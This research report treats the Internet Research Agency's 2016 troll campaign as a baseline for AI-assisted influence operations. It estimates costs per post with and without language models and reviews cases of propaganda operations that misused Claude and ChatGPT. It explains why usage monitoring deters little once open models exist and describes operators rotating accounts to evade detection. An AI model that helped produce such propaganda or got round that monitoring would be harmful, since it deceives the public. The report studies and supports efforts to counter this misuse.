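# The Internet Research Agency's 2016 influence campaign as a baseline for AI propaganda

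## The Internet Research Agency and its campaign around the 2016 election

The Internet Research Agency (IRA) was a company in St. Petersburg, Russia, that paid people to post on social media under false identities. From 2014 one of its departments focused on the United States, and during the 2016 presidential campaign it attacked Hillary Clinton and supported Donald Trump. Its employees posed as American Christians, Texans, Muslims, Black activists and gun owners. They did this by hand, before large language models (AI systems that write text in response to instructions) could do it. American investigators later obtained much of what they wrote and some of their internal instructions. Because the campaign was measured and predates generative AI, it can serve as a baseline for comparison with later operations.

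The Internet Research Agency (IRA) ran an influence operation, a covert or deceptive effort to sway the opinions or behaviour of a target audience. Here, "troll" means a person paid to post under a false identity, rather than the everyday sense of anyone who posts to provoke. Each troll wrote through one or more personas, invented identities with a history and a character. The IRA also ran bots, accounts that post or share automatically, but the trolls make the case interesting as a comparison because a language model might take over their work.

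### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the public record traces back to five documents, which draw on one another. In February 2018 a grand jury indicted the IRA on evidence from the special counsel, Robert Mueller. The indictment quotes internal messages and describes the company's budget, travel and rallies. Two studies for the Senate followed in December 2018, both based on data provided by the platforms. Renee DiResta led one at New Knowledge, a cybersecurity company. Phil Howard of the Oxford Internet Institute and John Kelly of Graphika, a firm that analyses social media, led the other. These two studies supply most of the post counts and the analysis of whom the posts targeted.

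Mueller's *Report On The Investigation Into Russian Interference In The 2016 Presidential Election* concluded in March 2019 that Russia had interfered mainly through two operations, one of them the IRA's. Attorney General William Barr released the text that April with many passages blacked out, mainly to protect continuing cases, according to The Intercept's *Annotating Special Counsel Robert Mueller's Redacted Report* (2019). The fullest account of the social media campaign is the second volume of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, published in October 2019. It draws on the other four accounts and adds testimony. The committee relied largely on social media companies to identify Russian accounts and warned that nobody knows the full scope of the activity, so the totals are probably too low.

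### The company and its American department

Yevgeny Prigozhin funded the IRA. He was a restaurant owner whose catering contracts with the Russian government earned him the nickname "Putin's chef", and he had links to the Wagner Group, a private military force. The IRA's funding came through a larger operation called Project Lakhta, which operated inside Russia and abroad on a budget of more than a million dollars a month. By 2015 the IRA had an estimated 400 employees, and most of its departments had nothing to do with the United States.

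It is less clear how far the Kremlin directed the IRA's work than who paid for it. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the Russian government tasked and supported the IRA, and it called Vladimir Putin's denial of any knowledge false. Its published reasons are Prigozhin's closeness to senior officials, the campaign's aims, and the campaign's fit with other Russian interference. The committee blacked out much of its section on Prigozhin and the Kremlin, so outsiders cannot check the rest of its evidence. In *Prigozhin's propaganda team*, Poliakoff and Toepfl worked instead from 350 CVs that former employees had posted on Russian job sites. They describe a private firm, aligned with the Kremlin but organised much like a mid-sized PR company. The two accounts could both be true, because governments hire contractors and employees are unlikely to mention government orders in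 their CVs.

By April 2014 the IRA had set up a department that targeted only the American public. Staff called it the "translator project", and by July 2016 it had over 80 employees. In June 2014 two women from the company, Aleksandra Krylova and Anna Bogacheva, got visas for a scouting trip to the United States. According to the indictment, they bought cameras, SIM cards and disposable phones, worked out evacuation plans, and then stopped in nine states.

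The Senate committee judged the trip a small part of the preparation. Staff did much of their preparing at desks in St. Petersburg. A former employee told the Russian outlet Dozhd that they had to study tens of thousands of comments to see how Americans argue online. Staff sometimes asked Americans directly. One employee, posing as an American, talked to a grassroots group in Texas and learned that the agency should focus on "purple states like Colorado, Virginia & Florida", which either party could win.

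### From persona to political message

The IRA had already used its technique of mixing political posts with everyday ones on Russian readers. One former employee remembered writing about cakes and favourite songs and occasionally slipping in a post about the "fascist" government in Kyiv. The American department did much the same in English.

The campaign began with invented American personas. Managers split the writers into day and night shifts to match American time zones and circulated lists of US holidays. Proxy services hid the location of the computers. The writers often created accounts on several platforms for the same persona, so that anyone who looked the person up would find a consistent trail.

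The agency then used harmless posts to attract followers to the persona. The Oxford and Graphika study describes posts that appealed to things a group already cared about, such as support for veterans or pride in Black heritage, and only later material meant to make the group angry. Kelly told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that a propaganda outfit publishes mostly factual material so that people take it seriously, and can then "slip in the wrong thing at exactly the right time".

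The Facebook page "Army of Jesus" shows how the agency placed a political message among religious posts. The page claimed to offer Christian themes and Bible passages, and it had over 216,000 followers when Facebook took it down. On 26 October 2016 it posted that people have always needed to walk with Jesus. On 29 October it posted about having Jesus in one's soul, and on 31 October it posted two more religious messages, one of which began "Rise and shine". On 1 November, a week before the election, it posted "HILLARY APPROVES REMOVAL OF GOD FROM THE PLEDGE OF ALLEGIANCE." The next day it returned to religious messages, advising followers to hold on to God.

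The Senate committee picked those six posts to illustrate a pattern it saw throughout the IRA's output, so they aren't evidence of how common political posts were. The best figures on that come from the New Knowledge study, which found that roughly 6% of the IRA's tweets, 18% of its Instagram posts and 7% of its Facebook posts mentioned Clinton or Trump by name. (More than half of the IRA's tweets were in Russian, which may be one reason the Twitter share is so low.) These figures cover posts from after election day as well, and they leave out political posts that named neither candidate, such as some about police violence or immigration. Still, someone who followed one of these accounts would mostly have seen posts that had no direct bearing on whom to vote for.

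### What the IRA was trying to do

Those low percentages could mean that the election was a sideline, or that the harmless posts were there to make the few political ones believable. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence prefers the second explanation and warns against inferring motives from counts. That argument is somewhat weak on its own, because almost any mix of posts would fit it. The IRA's internal instructions are better evidence of its motives. It told employees to "use any opportunity to criticize Hillary and the rest", except Trump and Clinton's Democratic rival Bernie Sanders, whom the IRA supported. A reviewer inside the company faulted one employee for publishing too few posts against Clinton.

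The executive summary of Mueller's report describes a general programme in 2014 and 2015 to undermine the American electoral system that by early 2016 had become a targeted operation for Trump and against Clinton. During the primaries the trolls also attacked Republicans, including Ted Cruz, Marco Rubio and Jeb Bush. Left-leaning personas backed Sanders or the Green candidate, Jill Stein. The New Knowledge team found no pro-Clinton content.

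The IRA's older aim was to sow division, and it kept that aim after the election. The former employee who spoke to Dozhd said that the American department's task was to set Americans against their own government, and that it had orders not to promote Russia or Putin because Americans rarely talk about either. In November 2016 the IRA organised a rally in New York to support the president-elect and, at about the same time, another in the city called "Trump is NOT my President".

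The IRA gave Black Americans more attention than any other group. Over 66% of its Facebook advertisements contained a term related to race, and five of its ten biggest Instagram accounts addressed Black audiences. Some of the messages discouraged people from voting. Young Mie Kim, a researcher on digital advertising whose work the Senate committee cites, sorted these into calls to boycott the election, promotion of a third candidate, and attacks on the candidate the audience was likely to support. All of them targeted non-white people or likely Clinton voters, and she found nothing comparable aimed at the right. DiResta's team found the same pattern, with slogans such as "Our Votes Don't Matter" and "A Vote for Jill Stein is Not a Wasted Vote", and so did Howard's. This is strong evidence of intent, but it doesn't show whether anyone stayed at home as a result.

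### Rallies with unwitting Americans

The IRA also tried to get people to attend events in person, using Americans who did not know whom they were dealing with. It first tried this in New York in the spring of 2015 by offering free hot dogs. The Russian news outlet RBC reported that enough people responded that the IRA began regularly using Facebook's tool for announcing events. Facebook later counted at least 130 events that IRA pages had promoted. Some 62,500 users clicked to say they would attend, though such clicks are a poor measure of actual attendance.

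The best-known case took place in Houston on 21 May 2016. An IRA page called "Heart of Texas" called on its followers to protest against Islam outside the Islamic Da'wah Center at noon. Another IRA page, "United Muslims of America", invited its own followers to the same place at the same time to defend Islamic knowledge. Both groups came, and the confrontation escalated to verbal attacks. The IRA spent about $200 promoting the two events, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence.

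Three months later the trolls organised rallies across Florida under the name "Florida Goes Trump". They contacted local supporters and campaign staff, and paid participants to portray Clinton in a cage on the back of a flatbed truck. In some cases the Trump campaign helped with materials or promotion. According to the U.S. Department of Justice summary, Mueller's investigators found no evidence that any American had conspired or coordinated with the IRA. Other recruits had no link to either campaign. For example, an IRA page called "BlackFist" paid a Black activist about $700 to teach twelve self-defence classes in a park.

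### The separate operation by military intelligence

The IRA's campaign was separate from the hacking and leaking operation run by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, though accounts of "Russian interference" often conflate the two. The GRU began hacking the email accounts of Clinton's campaign staff in March 2016 and broke into Democratic Party networks in April. It released the stolen material through two invented personas, DCLeaks and Guccifer 2.0, and through WikiLeaks. Mueller treated the GRU's operation as the second of Russia's two main operations, and it led to a separate indictment in July 2018.

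The GRU also ran fake social media accounts, including a Facebook user named "Alice Donovan", so the two operations cannot be neatly divided into posting and hacking. They may have been connected. IRA accounts sent nearly 18,000 tweets on 6 October 2016, the day before WikiLeaks began publishing the emails of Clinton's campaign chairman, John Podesta. Researchers at Clemson University suspected that the timing was deliberate, but the Senate committee noted that nobody had established a clear connection. A comparison with AI propaganda has to treat the operations separately, because the effect of the stolen emails on the race does not measure what a troll's post can do.

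### What became of the charges, Prigozhin and the IRA

The 2018 indictment named 13 people and three companies (Associated Press, *DOJ dropping case for 2 Russian companies in troll probe*, 2020). The main charge was conspiracy to defraud the United States by deceiving the agencies that regulate foreign influence in elections. One of Prigozhin's companies, Concord Management and Consulting, contested the case. In March 2020, a month before the trial, prosecutors asked to drop the charges against Concord and a sister company. They argued that Concord had no presence in the United States and faced no meaningful punishment, according to the motion quoted in Jurecic's *U.S. Moves to Dismiss Case Against Company Linked to IRA Troll Farm* (2020). They also said the company was using the proceedings to learn how the United States detects foreign interference (Connecticut Public, 2020). The judge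 agreed to the dismissal, so the trial that would have tested the indictment's evidence did not take place. HSToday noted that the charges against the IRA and the 13 individuals were still on file that month, but none of those defendants had appeared in court.

Prigozhin denied any connection to the IRA for years, then confirmed in February 2023 that he was behind it (The Moscow Times, 2023). In June 2023 he led the Wagner Group in a failed mutiny, and in August he died in a plane crash (The Moscow Times, 2025). Days after the mutiny, Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Prigozhin's media holding Patriot and troll factory cease operations* (2023) reported the IRA's closure, citing a local outlet, Rotonda. The state agency TASS, citing employees, confirmed the closure of Prigozhin's wider media group. Poliakoff and Toepfl also date the end of the IRA to 2023.

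*Prigozhin's troll factories in Russia* (Koval, 2023) quotes observers who doubted that the trolling would stop, and they seem to have been right. A Russian network called Storm-1516 has spread fabricated stories in several Western countries since 2023. Microsoft calls it a likely offshoot of the IRA, according to *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (DFRLab, 2026). *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (Meduza, 2026) reports that former employees of the troll factory are believed to work for the network.

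### Why the case serves as a baseline

Influence operations are secret, so outsiders usually see only the posts. For the IRA, we also have staff accounts of their working day, budget figures from an indictment, and platform data on what people saw. Having all of these for one operation is rare, and they come from a time when people did all the writing.

A comparison with AI needs three quantities. The first is cost per post, the spending on writing and checking content divided by the number of usable posts. The second is exposure, which means one appearance of a post in a given person's feed, whether or not the person read it. The third is effect per exposure, the average change in opinion or behaviour that one such appearance causes. Roughly, they combine like this:

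total effect = (content budget ÷ cost per post) × exposures per post × effect per exposure

If a language model halves the cost per post, the same budget buys twice as many posts. The total effect doubles only if the extra posts get as many exposures each as the old ones did and each exposure works as well as before. Cheaper writing changes little if people's feeds are already full or the effect per exposure is close to zero. AI could also increase the number of exposures per post or the effect of each exposure. An AI agent (a language model that pursues a goal over many steps, for instance by running accounts) might take over the slow work of winning followers, and a model that tailors its arguments to each reader might persuade more people per exposure.

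Reach and engagement are more familiar than these measures but are poor substitutes for them. Reach is a platform's estimate of how many people may have been shown any of the content, so someone who scrolled past a single post counts the same as someone who saw hundreds. Engagement is the total number of likes, shares, comments and similar reactions, many of which may come from people who already agreed with the post.

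## What it costs to produce the posts, by hand and with language models

The cost per post in 2016 depends on what the IRA paid its trolls and how much they wrote. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from press reports of former employees' accounts and leaked files, which the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence compiled. The company's 400 or so employees worked 12-hour shifts in nearly 40 rooms. Managers watched them on CCTV and closely tracked page views, clicks and posts. Each morning the writers received "technical tasks", which named a news story and the conclusion their comments should reach.

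Ludmila Savchuk, a former employee, had to write five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments on other trolls' posts per shift. According to documents that Russian hackers leaked in 2014, a troll on Facebook ran six accounts, published at least three posts a day and had to win 500 subscribers within a month, while the norm on Twitter was ten accounts and 50 tweets a day.

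One former employee earned about 45,000 rubles a month, then roughly $700, and the agency penalised people who missed their quota or copied earlier posts. Trolls who wrote in English could earn up to 65,000 rubles, or about $1,000. Another former employee, Marat Mindiyarov, said the Facebook department paid double, and that applicants had to pass a test of their English, their grasp of American politics and their hostility to the United States. In both accounts, the IRA paid more for passable English, which language models now produce almost for free.

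Project Lakhta had a budget of over $1.25 million a month, but most of it paid for work other than the American campaign. The Senate committee's findings obscure this by calling the sum the IRA's operational costs. At the top rate of $1,000 a month, wages for the 80 or so people in the American department would come to about $80,000 a month, or 6% of the Lakhta budget. Managers, offices, equipment and travel would add to that. Advertising would add little, since the IRA spent only about $100,000 on Facebook advertisements over two years.

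### A cost model from 2023

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, used wage and quota figures like these to estimate what a propagandist could save with a language model. If w is a writer's hourly wage and L is the number of posts the writer produces in an hour, then

cost of a hand-written post = w ÷ L

Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour from IRA job advertisements and a 2022 newspaper investigation of Cyber Front Z, an apparently related troll operation. Output ranged from 5 posts an hour for IRA staff on Twitter to 25 for people writing short comments at Cyber Front Z. Those ranges give a cost of $0.06 to $1.91 per post, with an average of $0.44. The average is a reasonable guess that assumes every wage and speed within the ranges is equally likely.

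Savchuk's quota works out at 14 to 18 items an hour, most of them comments. At 45,000 rubles a month and Musser's assumed 160 to 240 working hours, each item would have cost between 16 and 32 cents, a little below his average but well within the range.

Musser then supposed that a model writes drafts and a person checks each one before it goes out:

cost of a post with a model = (w ÷ (α × L) + IC) ÷ p

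Here α is the number of drafts a person can prompt for and check in the time it takes to write one post. IC is the cost of running the model for one draft, and p is the share of drafts that are usable, perhaps after a light edit. Dividing by p accounts for the time and computing spent on drafts the reviewer throws away.

If a writer earns $4 an hour and produces 10 posts an hour, each post costs $0.40 by hand. If the same person can review drafts five times as fast as writing them (α = 5), they review 50 an hour, at $0.08 each. The model adds $0.01 per draft, bringing the total to $0.09. If three drafts in four are usable, each usable post costs $0.09 ÷ 0.75, or $0.12, which is 70% less than by hand.

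A model can save money even if most of its drafts are unusable. In the example it breaks even when 22.5% of drafts are usable, and across 10,000 simulated combinations of the inputs Musser found an average threshold of about 25%. For a campaign of ten million posts and a model with 75% usable drafts, the average saving was over $3 million, with a 95% interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million. The estimate of α is especially uncertain because nobody had timed propagandists doing this work, so Musser had to infer it from studies of programmers using AI to write code.

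### Why monitoring deters so little

An AI company can watch how customers use its model and ban those who produce propaganda. Musser counted a ban as lost working time, assuming that a propagandist needs half an hour to two hours to open a new account and resume work. If the only alternative is to write by hand, bans can make the model not worth using, but the company would have to catch the propagandist about once in every 25 drafts.

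It matters much less once there is a decent open model, one that anybody can download and run without supervision. Suppose that in the example above an open model produces 70% usable drafts against 75% for the monitored one. The better model is then worth only about 0.6 cents more per draft. If each ban costs $5 of a worker's time, the propagandist will switch to the open model once bans come more often than about once in 800 drafts, and any further improvement in monitoring costs the propagandist nothing. In Musser's simulations, monitoring could add up to about $3.5 million to the cost of ten million posts when there was no open model. With an open model that worked 90% as well, it could add less than $250,000. (His sensitivity analysis gives $740,000 for a similar pair of models, which is still a modest obstacle for a government.)

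This argument covers only the propagandist's expenses. A company that detects an operation can also expose it and warn the social media platforms, and the propagandist may then lose a whole network of accounts. Musser's model has no term for this, so it probably understates the value of monitoring.

### The same example in 2026

Musser's prices date from the time of GPT-4, for which OpenAI charged about a quarter of a cent per 40-token post (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Model prices change quickly, so a range for 2026 is more useful than a single figure. Even if the model were free, the post in the example would cost 10.7 cents, because a person has to read the drafts. At any 2026 model price below one cent a draft, the post would cost between 10.7 and 12 cents.

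Quality matters more than price here. If every draft were usable, the cost would fall to $0.08, all of it the reviewer's wages. The big saving comes from dismissing the reviewer:

| Method | Cost per usable post | Cost of ten million usable posts |
|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | $0.40 | $4 million |
| Model at 1 cent a draft, with a reviewer | $0.12 | $1.2 million |
| Free model, with a reviewer | $0.107 | $1.07 million |
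| Free model, every draft usable, with a reviewer | $0.08 | $800,000 |
| Model at 1 cent a draft, no reviewer | $0.013 | $133,000 |

Without a reviewer, the operation also publishes the unusable drafts. In the last row, that means more than three million bad posts alongside the ten million good ones. Some could expose the operation, as happened in 2023 when networks of Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message. Better models make such accidents rarer. A propagandist who has spent months building a believable American persona would presumably care about them, but one who only wants to drown out a topic may not.

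### Did an IRA post really cost 44 cents?

The Russian outlet RBC reported that in the summer of 2016 the American department was publishing more than 1,000 pieces of content a week. Eighty people at $1,000 a month cost about $18,500 a week, which works out to roughly $18 an item, about forty times Musser's average. Each employee would have averaged 12 or 13 items a week, fewer than the 15 posts Savchuk had to write in one shift.

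Part of the gap probably comes from what RBC counted as an item. The Senate committee's totals are 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets. Over the three and a half years from the department's creation to the removal of its accounts in autumn 2017, the Facebook and Instagram posts average just under 1,000 a week. That is close enough to RBC's figure to suggest that RBC left out tweets and comments. If the department also wrote all the tweets that were not in Russian, the cost drops to around 60 cents an item. This estimate is crude because output rose and fell, the staff was smaller in earlier years and bots sent some of the tweets, but it brings the two calculations closer together.

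The rest of the gap comes from work other than writing, such as doing research, maintaining the personas and contacting activists. For a page with hundreds of thousands of followers, $18 per post may be a fair price, because it includes a share of the cost of attracting those followers.

Musser deliberately left out the work of maintaining accounts. He modelled an existing propaganda outlet that already had its accounts, and noted that maintaining them often costs more than the content. Including that work greatly reduces the share of the total cost that AI can save. If writing makes up 44 cents of an item's $18 cost, cutting the cost of writing by 70% reduces the total by less than 2%. A language model would then make spam and comment-flooding much cheaper but hardly change the cost of a campaign built on personas, unless it could also take over the work on the personas.

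### What the forecasters expected

In January 2023, researchers from the Stanford Internet Observatory, Georgetown University and OpenAI published *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, a forecast of how language models would change propaganda. Josh Goldstein, then at Stanford, led the work. According to the summary in Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, the researchers expected changes in who runs influence operations, how the operators behave and what they publish, including more actors and more outsourcing to private firms. Renee DiResta, who led the New Knowledge study of the IRA and worked with Goldstein, says in the McCourt School of Public Policy's *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained* that they warned early on that language models could make operations cheaper, easier to scale and better written. The forecast left open whether propagandists would build special models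 or use general ones.

The prediction about scale has the most direct test. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared articles from a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it began using generative AI. Dolan (2025), in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, reports that the site published significantly more afterwards and that readers found the articles no less credible or persuasive. This is better evidence than a laboratory test, because real propagandists made the choices. But the study covers one site and has no control group, and the site's owners may have adopted AI because they had already decided to expand. The increase in output also doesn't establish the cost of each article.

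### What AI companies have caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its model, Claude, and that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Several of them used very few people to do what the IRA needed a department to do. In Kenya, one person told Claude to write political tweets in batches of exactly 50 and to make them look spontaneous. In the leaked documents, 50 tweets was an IRA troll's quota for a full day. The person in Kenya also used the same template to advertise shops.

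In Bangladesh, a single operator wrote a program that had Claude generate 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 image prompts at a time. Other software turned the results into videos and scheduled them on YouTube up to a month ahead, with little human oversight. The last row of the table therefore now has a real example. The operator also rotated through 29 Claude accounts to get around usage limits and detection, roughly as Musser imagined propagandists would respond to bans.

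As expected, influence work was also outsourced to companies. Anthropic traced about 70 fake local news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, often rewriting one story with opposite political slants for different audiences, though most of the articles drew little visible response. A technology company in Istanbul sold a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections that ran about a thousand fake accounts. The company used Claude to build software that made new accounts look established before deploying them and kept changing their internet addresses. Musser's model leaves out this account upkeep, and here AI reduced the labour it takes.

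AI has also taken over some of the management that people did at the IRA. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic had Claude draft employment contracts that required political loyalty, score staff articles and recommend whom to dismiss. In another case, AI did the persona work. People linked to an Iranian opposition group had an AI agent study about 8,400 posts by a real activist, then talk to his contacts in his name.

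Anthropic chose these nine cases because they were notable, and its data covers only people who use Claude. An operation with its own model would not show up in that data, so the fact that all nine relied on a general-purpose model doesn't settle the forecasters' question about specialized models.

### Better English, and still a large staff

Language models improve on the IRA most clearly in their use of language. *The GoLaxy Revelations* (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025) discusses this change alongside leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that builds propaganda systems. In that discussion, DiResta recalled that IRA trolls got slang wrong, particularly when they posed as Black Americans. To avoid such mistakes they plagiarised, for instance by putting their own logos on memes from the conservative group Turning Point USA. The mistakes and the copying both helped researchers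 find them. A language model can write new text in the right idiom, which removes the mistakes and most of the need to copy. Image generators can similarly replace the profile pictures that the trolls used to steal from real people.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a close modern counterpart to the IRA's American department. The operators of this newer campaign wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese and asked for posts in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. OpenAI thinks they were probably a social media team at a private company working for provincial governments. They repeatedly requested output in both English and Chinese, perhaps to check the posts before publishing them. If so, the reviewer in Musser's formula no longer needs the English skills that the IRA tested for and paid extra to get.

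Choosing what to post about has changed less. Chinese accounts have joined the American argument over data centres, which already worried many people because of electricity prices and water use. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta compares these accounts with the Russian trolls, who also exploited conflicts they had not created.

Operations that use AI can still have a large staff. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to edit its status reports and seemed to have at least hundreds of people working on it.

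## How the posts reach an audience

Writing ten times as many posts doesn't help a propagandist if nobody sees them. The main evidence of who saw what in the IRA's campaign comes from the social media companies, and their best-known totals measure different things.

### What the 2016 figures count

Facebook found 470 IRA accounts, which published about 80,000 posts between January 2015 and August 2017. The Senate's researchers had only 61,500 posts, from 81 of the roughly 120 pages. In *Testimony of Colin Stretch* (2017), Facebook's general counsel estimated that about 29 million people had at least one post appear in their feeds directly from an IRA page. Including people who may have received a post because a friend shared it, liked it or followed the page brings the total to about 126 million. The television station KJRH reported that Facebook did not know how many of the 126 million scrolled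 past the post or never logged in that day.

Stretch also testified that Facebook delivered over 33 trillion items to American feeds in this period, and that about one in 23,000 came from the IRA. That implies roughly 1.4 billion exposures, or around 18,000 per post. Each of the 126 million people reached had an average of 11 exposures in 32 months, while the average user received more than 200,000 items. Few people had close to 11 exposures, though. On Twitter, at least, a small minority of users saw most of the IRA's material.

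Twitter's best-known figure, about 1.4 million, is the number of people it notified after linking 3,814 accounts to the IRA (its page now gives 3,841). According to Twitter (2018), the notices went to US users with an active email address who had interacted with the accounts in certain ways, such as following one or liking a tweet. They left out many people who had only seen the tweets, so the figure underestimates reach.

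The figure usually cited for Instagram is 187 million engagements, nearly all of them likes. One person can like hundreds of posts, so the figure isn't a count of people. Facebook told the Senate that 16 million Americans may have seen IRA material on Instagram from October 2016 onwards, and another four million before then, though Fortune (2017) noted that the earlier data was less complete. Dividing the engagements by those 20 million people gives about nine per person, compared with 0.6 on Facebook.

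Instagram followers may have been keener, but there are other explanations. In the New Knowledge study, *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency*, DiResta, Shaffer and colleagues suspect that the 20 million figure is too low because Instagram had no built-in sharing button and reposts were hard to trace. They also say the IRA may have used click farms, businesses that sell fake likes, since a few of its accounts referred to one.

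Another popular figure, that over 30 million American users shared the IRA's Facebook and Instagram posts, is almost certainly wrong. CyberScoop reported it from the Oxford and Graphika study, but DiResta and colleagues counted 30.4 million shares on Facebook in total. Both numbers could be right only if hardly anyone shared more than once, so the 30 million is probably a count of shares mistaken for a count of people.

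Even a perfect count of viewers would overstate how many voters the campaign reached before the election. The Facebook data runs for more than nine months past election day, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the IRA's activity rose after the vote, by 59% on Facebook and 238% on Instagram. Only 44% of its ad impressions, or appearances on a screen, came before the election. The totals also include people too young to vote, since the IRA aimed some advertisements for its joke pages at boys as young as 15.

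Much of the content also had little to do with the election. Even in the ten weeks before the vote, the IRA's accounts sent about 176,000 tweets, and Twitter classed only 8.4% of them, fewer than 15,000, as related to the election.

### How the IRA built its audience

By early 2015 the IRA was creating pages and groups as well as individual personas, and some of the pages and groups attracted large followings. According to Mueller's report for the U.S. Department of Justice, "United Muslims of America" had over 300,000 followers and "Don't Shoot Us" had over 250,000 when Facebook removed them.

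Twenty of the agency's Facebook pages drew more than 99% of the engagement with all its pages there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New report on Russian disinformation, prepared for the Senate* (2018), and only 33 of the 81 pages in the Senate's data had more than 1,000 followers. This imbalance is the best argument that cheap text could increase reach. If nobody can predict which page will become popular, an operation that can make ten times as many pages should have more successes, as long as the platforms don't remove the extra pages or show them to fewer people.

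"Black Matters", a mid-sized effort, illustrates the work behind one attempt. The IRA launched it as a Facebook page in June 2015 and added a website, a podcast, 95 YouTube videos and accounts on several other platforms. It changed the logo more than once and advertised for American writers. Other IRA pages promoted it, so that someone who followed one would repeatedly see the others. The IRA's pages for Black audiences also shared a great deal of material from genuine Black media, and outside pages with large followings, including that of the activist group Color of Change, shared articles from Black Matters. A language model could write the articles and much of the podcast, but it would not supply the outside pages' followers, whom the IRA wanted to reach by getting those pages' attention.

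Sharing by ordinary users mattered even more. Facebook's two estimates, 29 million and 126 million, imply that over three quarters of the people in the larger total could have seen the IRA's posts only through somebody they knew. The most popular IRA post about Trump, a conspiracy theory about Barack Obama and Sharia law, got 312,632 shares in January 2017. An AI model can produce many variants of such a post, but they spread this way only if real people want to share them.

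In its manual, the IRA told staff to cultivate influential people and to count a single share by one of them as a success. Its most useful account for this was @TEN_GOP, which claimed to speak for Tennessee Republicans. Donald Trump Jr., campaign manager Kellyanne Conway and several others around Trump cited or retweeted it. Michael McFaul, a former ambassador to Russia, replied to another IRA persona, Jenn Abrams, which had 70,000 followers. Language models probably make it easier to reach such people, because an account that can reply to every prominent person at any hour has more chances of being noticed.

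News organisations also quoted IRA tweets as the views of ordinary Americans. A January 2016 *Washington Post* article about Ted Cruz and "New York values" cited one. The platforms' totals exclude people who read the IRA's words in news articles, which is one reason those totals are too low. Reporters looking for reactions need short, quotable opinions soon after an event, and language models are good at producing those.

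Advertising got the most attention at first, but it was a small part of the campaign. The IRA bought about 3,500 advertisements on Facebook and Instagram for roughly $100,000. Stretch estimated that 11.4 million Americans saw at least one, which works out to less than a cent per person. *Hard Questions* (Schrage, 2017), a statement from Facebook, reported that a quarter of the advertisements were never shown to anyone and that half cost less than $3.

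The Senate committee concluded that advertisements were "not key" to the IRA's activity. That is fair as a description of their volume, but it may underrate how much they helped pages get started. Many of the advertisements urged people to follow a page. "Back the Badge", a pro-police page, had about 111,000 followers, and its advertisements drew 73,000 clicks. If every click produced a follower, advertising accounted for two thirds of the page's audience. The true share must be lower, because not every click produced a follower. Advertisements for another page, "Brown Power", got 695,000 clicks, but the page had only 204,000 followers. Facebook gave the researchers no data on how people came to follow the pages. Almost all the cost of an advertisement is its placement, so cheaper writing saves almost nothing.

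Finally, the IRA used bots on Twitter to retweet its posts and push hashtags up the rankings. According to the manual, staff maintained the bots by hand, giving each one a gender and a race, repairing faulty ones every day and registering new ones to replace those that Twitter banned. The bots mostly posted headlines and repeated other accounts. Language models make the most direct difference here, because a bot that uses one can write something new each time and hold a conversation, which only the trolls could do in 2016.

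### How AI-assisted operations have fared

In November 2025 Graphika published case studies of nine operations that used generative AI, eight of them favourable to Russia or China. AI had increased the operations' speed and output, but their content was poor and few real people engaged with it. For example, a network very likely based in China used AI to summarise and translate articles from Chinese state television for 11 websites, and left the broadcaster's logo on some of the pictures. Another Chinese operation, Sneer Review, wrote both posts and the comments beneath them, and sometimes reused the same comments week after week. Its accounts on X got little attention except from other fake accounts.

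Graphika's evidence on reach is mixed in places. Shadow Play, a group of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels with AI voiceovers, got 120 million views on about 4,500 videos. That is about 27,000 views per video, more than the average IRA post on Facebook got in exposures, and watching a video usually takes more effort than scrolling past a post. Graphika discounts the total because some videos had no comments and others had comments that looked fake. Someone may have bought the views, but Graphika judged reach mainly by likes, comments and shares, which miss people who watch without reacting.

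CopyCop, a Russian operation that set up more than 200 websites in 2025, poses a similar problem. Graphika found minimal engagement with its posts. But Graphika also cites Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, whose report on Storm-1516 concluded that the operation had achieved very high visibility. Both findings can be true if an invented story spreads through other people's accounts while the original post gets little attention.

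OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes an operation that put more effort into looking respectable. It promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts in Israel whose index of national sovereignty flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The operators prompted ChatGPT in Russian, mainly to write social media posts about the institute. They also had it write replies to real users on the newsletter platform Substack, usually with a request to follow the institute's channel.

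Most of the posts got few views, and the institute's official accounts had few subscribers. The operation did better on Telegram, where its channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. One operator had made logos for a dozen channels aimed at Germany, the United States and other countries. If all twelve were that size, they would have had at most 240,000 followers in total, with some people counted more than once, whereas the IRA's Facebook pages had 3.3 million.

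OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure published by Brookings of how far an operation's material spreads. This means its material appeared on several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real communities. Higher categories require, for example, mainstream press coverage or repetition by celebrities, and the IRA achieved both.

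Matryoshka, a pro-Russian network that Graphika had studied under the name Operation Overload, clearly failed to reach an audience during the US midterm elections of November 2026. Its posts had inflated view counts and drew few reactions. Storm-1516, the network that may employ former IRA staff, may have succeeded with one post that passed 1.3 million views. That is about 70 times the IRA's average on Facebook, but it compares a single hit with an average, and some IRA posts also did far better than average. The view count also includes repeat views and people outside the United States, so it doesn't establish how many American voters saw the post.

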